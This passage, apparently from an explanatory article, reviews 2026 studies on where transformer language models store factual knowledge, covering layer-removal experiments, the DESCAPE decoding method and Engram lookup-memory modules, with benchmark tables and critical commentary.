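| HellaSwag | Llama 3.1 8B | Scores given options | Early | 30 |
| Key-value retrieval | Llama 3.1 8B | Scores given options | First few | 80 |
| Key-value retrieval | LLaMA-1 7B | Scores given options | First two, with smaller losses in the middle | 60 |
| MathQA | Llama 3.1 8B | Scores given options | Early and middle | 6 |
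| GSM8K | Qwen3-8B | Writes out a solution | Several, including 6, 23 and 35 | More than 50 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B, original and distilled | Writes out a solution | Early and middle | 60 or more |

Song and colleagues conclude that knowledge and retrieval are concentrated in shallow layers, while reasoning depends heavily on deeper ones. But their experiments don't isolate stored knowledge, so the results are not strong evidence for the layer pattern.

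Removing an early layer harms performance on nearly every task because it disrupts all the layers above it. Removing layer 6 from Qwen3-8B, or early layers from either Llama model, also lowers GSM8K scores. A large drop on HellaSwag therefore doesn't show that the removed layer stored the model's knowledge of everyday scenes.

Key-value retrieval requires a model to find the right pair in its prompt and copy it, which relies mainly on attention. It doesn't test stored knowledge, although Song and colleagues describe it as retrieval from "stored memory". In LLaMA-1 7B, removing layer 8 caused one of the unexpected losses in the middle of the model, and removing single attention heads from that layer lowered accuracy by up to 5 points.

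The way the model answers also affects which layers appear important. Song and colleagues showed this with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. When Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B only had to score text, removing the earliest layers did most of the damage. When the models had to write until they reached an answer to the same questions, removing middle and deeper layers also hurt performance.

Small errors have more chances to accumulate in a long answer. Suppose removing a layer lowers the chance of an acceptable next token from 99.9% to 99%. This would hardly affect a model that only picks an option, but if the model writes 200 tokens, its chance of avoiding any error would fall from 82% to 13%. In the table, the models wrote out their answers only on GSM8K, so the late-layer losses on that benchmark may reflect the length of the answers as much as the reasoning.

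A closer test of stored knowledge is to compare how Llama 3.1 8B, with a layer removed, answers OpenBookQA science questions with and without supporting evidence in the prompt. If the removed layer held the necessary facts, the evidence should make up for some of the loss. The evidence reduced the losses most when the removed layer was in the middle or deeper in the model, which suggests that the knowledge is in later layers than the usual pattern indicates. But a model without one of its first layers may be unable to process the evidence, so this comparison could easily miss facts stored there.

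### Steering generation with an MLP signal

Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, use MLP modules to reduce factual errors while a model writes. Their method, DESCAPE, adjusts the score of each candidate token according to how strongly it depends on a span of MLP layers:

δ = log P(token) − log P(token, MLP outputs in the span set to zero)

Ryu and colleagues chose the span by zeroing seven consecutive MLP modules at a time and measuring δ for correct answers to trivia questions. The largest effect came from layers 12 to 18 in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and from layers 20 to 26 in Mistral-7B. These spans are in the middle of the model or later, but the search could not have found a site before layer 8. It started there because they expected earlier layers to deal with the structure of language more than with facts.

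They also compared module types. The second column below gives the average effect on the right answer, and the third gives the difference in average δ between factual tokens and function words such as "the".

| Set to zero | Effect on the right answer | Factual tokens minus function words |
|---|---|---|
| MLP modules | 9.59 | 9.85 |
| Attention modules | 3.86 | 7.06 |
| Both | 8.44 | 9.82 |

If these are natural logarithms, removing the MLP modules made the right answer about 15,000 times less likely, while removing attention made it about 47 times less likely. Function words hardly depended on the MLP span, so the model hadn't stopped working altogether. But function words are easier to guess from the surrounding words, so the model might still predict them after damage that would stop it from predicting any less predictable word.

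One might expect DESCAPE to favor the tokens with the highest δ. It doesn't, because Ryu and colleagues found that unusually high values were more common among false tokens than among correct ones. The method rewards moderate values and penalizes extreme ones:

- If δ is between 0.5 and 3, the score is log p + 0.3.
- If δ is 3 or more, the score is log p − 0.5 · (δ − 3).
- If δ is below 0.5, the score stays at log p.

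Suppose a model has to name the Northern European country with the best school test results, and the right answer is Estonia. It gives "Finland" a probability of 0.5 with δ = 5, and "Estonia" a probability of 0.3 with δ = 2. Finland's score falls from −0.69 to −1.69, while Estonia's rises from −1.20 to −0.90, so Estonia now has the higher score.

The cutoff of 3 is hard to reconcile with the average effect of 9.59 for correct answers. Either a few very large values dominate that average, or the values used during generation are much lower, or the rule penalizes many correct tokens.

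In practice, a small trained probe estimates δ, so the model doesn't need to run twice. Generation takes 10% longer than when the model always picks the most likely token. DESCAPE builds on beam search, which keeps several possible continuations and chooses among them at the end, so beam search is a fairer baseline than ordinary generation. Each cell gives the scores for ordinary generation, beam search and DESCAPE, in that order.

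| Model | TruthfulQA, truthful × informative | FActScore | TriviaQA, exact match | Natural Questions, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.4 / 44.9 / 48.5 | 47.1 / 44.9 / 67.2 | 35.7 / 53.6 / 39.8 | 10.1 / 7.7 / 1.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 41.6 / 42.6 / 43.4 | 47.0 / 48.2 / 47.9 | 35.2 / 41.2 / 41.2 | 0.3 / 0.4 / 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.7 / 41.5 / 42.2 | 40.7 / 41.4 / 40.8 | 48.1 / 48.4 / 49.6 | 11.1 / 8.0 / 8.0 |

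The best result is Llama's gain of about 20 points on FActScore, which checks the individual claims in generated biographies. The other two models scored slightly below beam search on the same test. Llama improved on TruthfulQA because more of its answers were informative (78.2%, up from 69.9%), while the share of truthful answers fell from 62.9% to 62.0%.

Llama scored very low on Natural Questions partly because it gave long answers, which rarely match the expected text exactly. Asking for only a name or short phrase raised its score by 13 points.

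Another result casts doubt on whether the MLP signal itself causes the gains. Using the measured δ instead of the probe's estimate lowered the TruthfulQA score in all three models, for example from 48.5 to 46.7 in Llama. If the method worked by detecting how much a token relies on these modules, the exact value should do at least as well as an estimate. The probe may have learned something else that is useful. The layer pattern helped inspire the method, but it didn't predict which models or tests would benefit.

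### A lookup memory in an early layer

A transformer has to rebuild the meaning of a familiar name from its tokens each time the name appears. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), Cheng, Tian and colleagues at Peking University and the AI company DeepSeek gave models a separate memory, called Engram, for such token sequences.

At every position, Engram takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens and converts each sequence into row numbers with fixed formulas. It then reads those rows from large trained tables. At the end of "Alexander the Great", for example, it looks up both "the Great" and the full name. Two matrices turn the result into a key k and a value v, and a gate decides how much of the value to add to the residual stream:

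g = σ(h · k / √d), output = g · v

Here h is the model's current vector at that position, d is the number of entries in h, and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The model normalizes h and k before computing the gate. The rows depend only on the tokens, so the model uses the gate to suppress a lookup that doesn't fit the context.

Cheng and colleagues put a 1.6-billion-parameter Engram memory module into each layer of a 12-layer model in turn to find where it worked best. Prediction loss was 1.808 without the module and fell to its lowest, 1.770, with the module in layer 2. Loss was higher with the module in layer 1, and the benefit shrank as the module moved deeper than layer 2. Splitting the same memory between layers 2 and 6 lowered the loss slightly further, to 1.768.

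Their explanation is that the memory saves the most work if it acts before the model has assembled the name itself, but the gate depends on context, which takes at least one round of attention to gather. This fits well with the evidence that early layers combine the parts of a name and begin to retrieve its attributes. However, the result doesn't show where an ordinary transformer stores facts, because a memory can be most useful in a layer that feeds many others, whatever that layer normally contains.

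Cheng and colleagues then trained two 27-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts models on the same data. One had 17 fewer experts per layer and used the freed parameters for Engram modules in layers 2 and 15 of 30. A third model had a larger memory and 40 billion parameters in total.

| Benchmark | What it tests | No Engram, 27B | Engram, 27B | Engram, 40B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Facts, many about obscure subjects | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
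| TriviaQA | Trivia | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| MMLU | Exam questions | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | Science questions | 70.1 | 73.8 | 76.4 |
| BBH | Mostly reasoning | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |

At equal size, PopQA and TriviaQA gained the least of these five benchmarks, though they should have gained the most if Engram mainly gave the model room for more facts. The removed experts had probably held facts too, so replacing them with Engram's tables may have moved knowledge more than it added to it.

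The larger gain in reasoning fits Cheng and colleagues' view that the memory frees early layers for other work. The vectors after layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those after about layer 12 of the model without it. But a memory can't replace computation altogether. In smaller models, the best results came from giving the memory 20% to 25% of the parameters that are inactive on any one token and giving the experts the rest.

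### What a model loses without its memory

When Cheng and colleagues switched Engram off in a trained model, the model kept 29% to 44% of its scores on factual benchmarks, with the lowest figure on TriviaQA. It kept 81% to 93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the prompt. They caution that the model was not trained with Engram off, which could distort the results, especially on complex tasks.

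If the 27-billion-parameter Engram model keeps 29% of its TriviaQA score when its memory is switched off, it falls from 50.7 to about 15. The model trained without Engram reaches 48.8. The switch-off test therefore shows where this model stored its facts, but a transformer without the memory tables can learn nearly as many by using other weights.

The dependence is similar in a much larger model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes an architecture with Engram modules in blocks 2 and 15. In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) set the modules' tables to zero, and the model's PopQA score fell by 36.8 points from 52.4. Its answers were still well formed but named the wrong things. Because they zeroed both modules' tables at once, the result doesn't show how much knowledge the early module holds.

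The gates show where in a sentence the memory contributes. In "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", the gate is 0.035 at "The" but between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". So much of the memory's contribution comes at the subject's name, as in ordinary factual recall.

When Chen and colleagues compressed the tables to about one bit per number, accuracy fell most for rare names. It dropped by 6.24 points for the least popular quarter of subjects and by 1.51 points for the most popular quarter. In one example, the compressed model named Ellen Gilchrist as the author instead of Anthony Burgess.

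An early layer is a good place for a memory, but not the only one that works. *MeKi* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) places a memory beside the MLP module in every layer and looks up single tokens instead of sequences. In models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters in working memory, this raised average accuracy on ten benchmarks by 2.5 to 3.7 points at nearly the same speed on a phone. LongCat-Flash-Lite, according to *FactorEngram* (2026), adds its lookups to the input embeddings, before the first layer. *NGM* (2026) builds its memory from the model's existing token embeddings and needs no training.

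### When a memory doesn't help

Bi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Is Not Always Needed*, added Engram modules to two already trained models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, and tested them on biology and chemistry, with mixed results. Without other fine-tuning, the modules raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on questions about laboratory protocols from 46% to 53%, but lowered its accuracy on understanding molecules from 63% to 56%. Qwen3-8B scored 60% on the protocol questions with fine-tuning alone, but only 39% with both fine-tuning and the modules.

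The best layers for the memory also varied with the task. The memory worked best in layers 27 and 28 for finding errors in protocols, with an accuracy of 56.2%. Layers 15 and 16 were best for answering questions about protocols, at 52.8%, though the model gave fewer readable answers with the memory there. The model did best without the memory when putting protocol steps in order.

These results show that layer 2 isn't the best choice for every model and task, but they don't establish that scientific knowledge is stored in late layers. In a related test, Qwen2.5-7B found errors with 55.6% accuracy without the memory and 56.2% with it, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

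Much of the difference from DeepSeek's results may come from when the memory was added. Cheng and colleagues trained the memory and the model together, so the early layers could rely on the tables for names and phrases from the start. Bi and colleagues added a memory to Qwen models whose early layers had already learned to process names. A lookup in layer 2 would repeat that work, and might disturb the later layers that depend on it.
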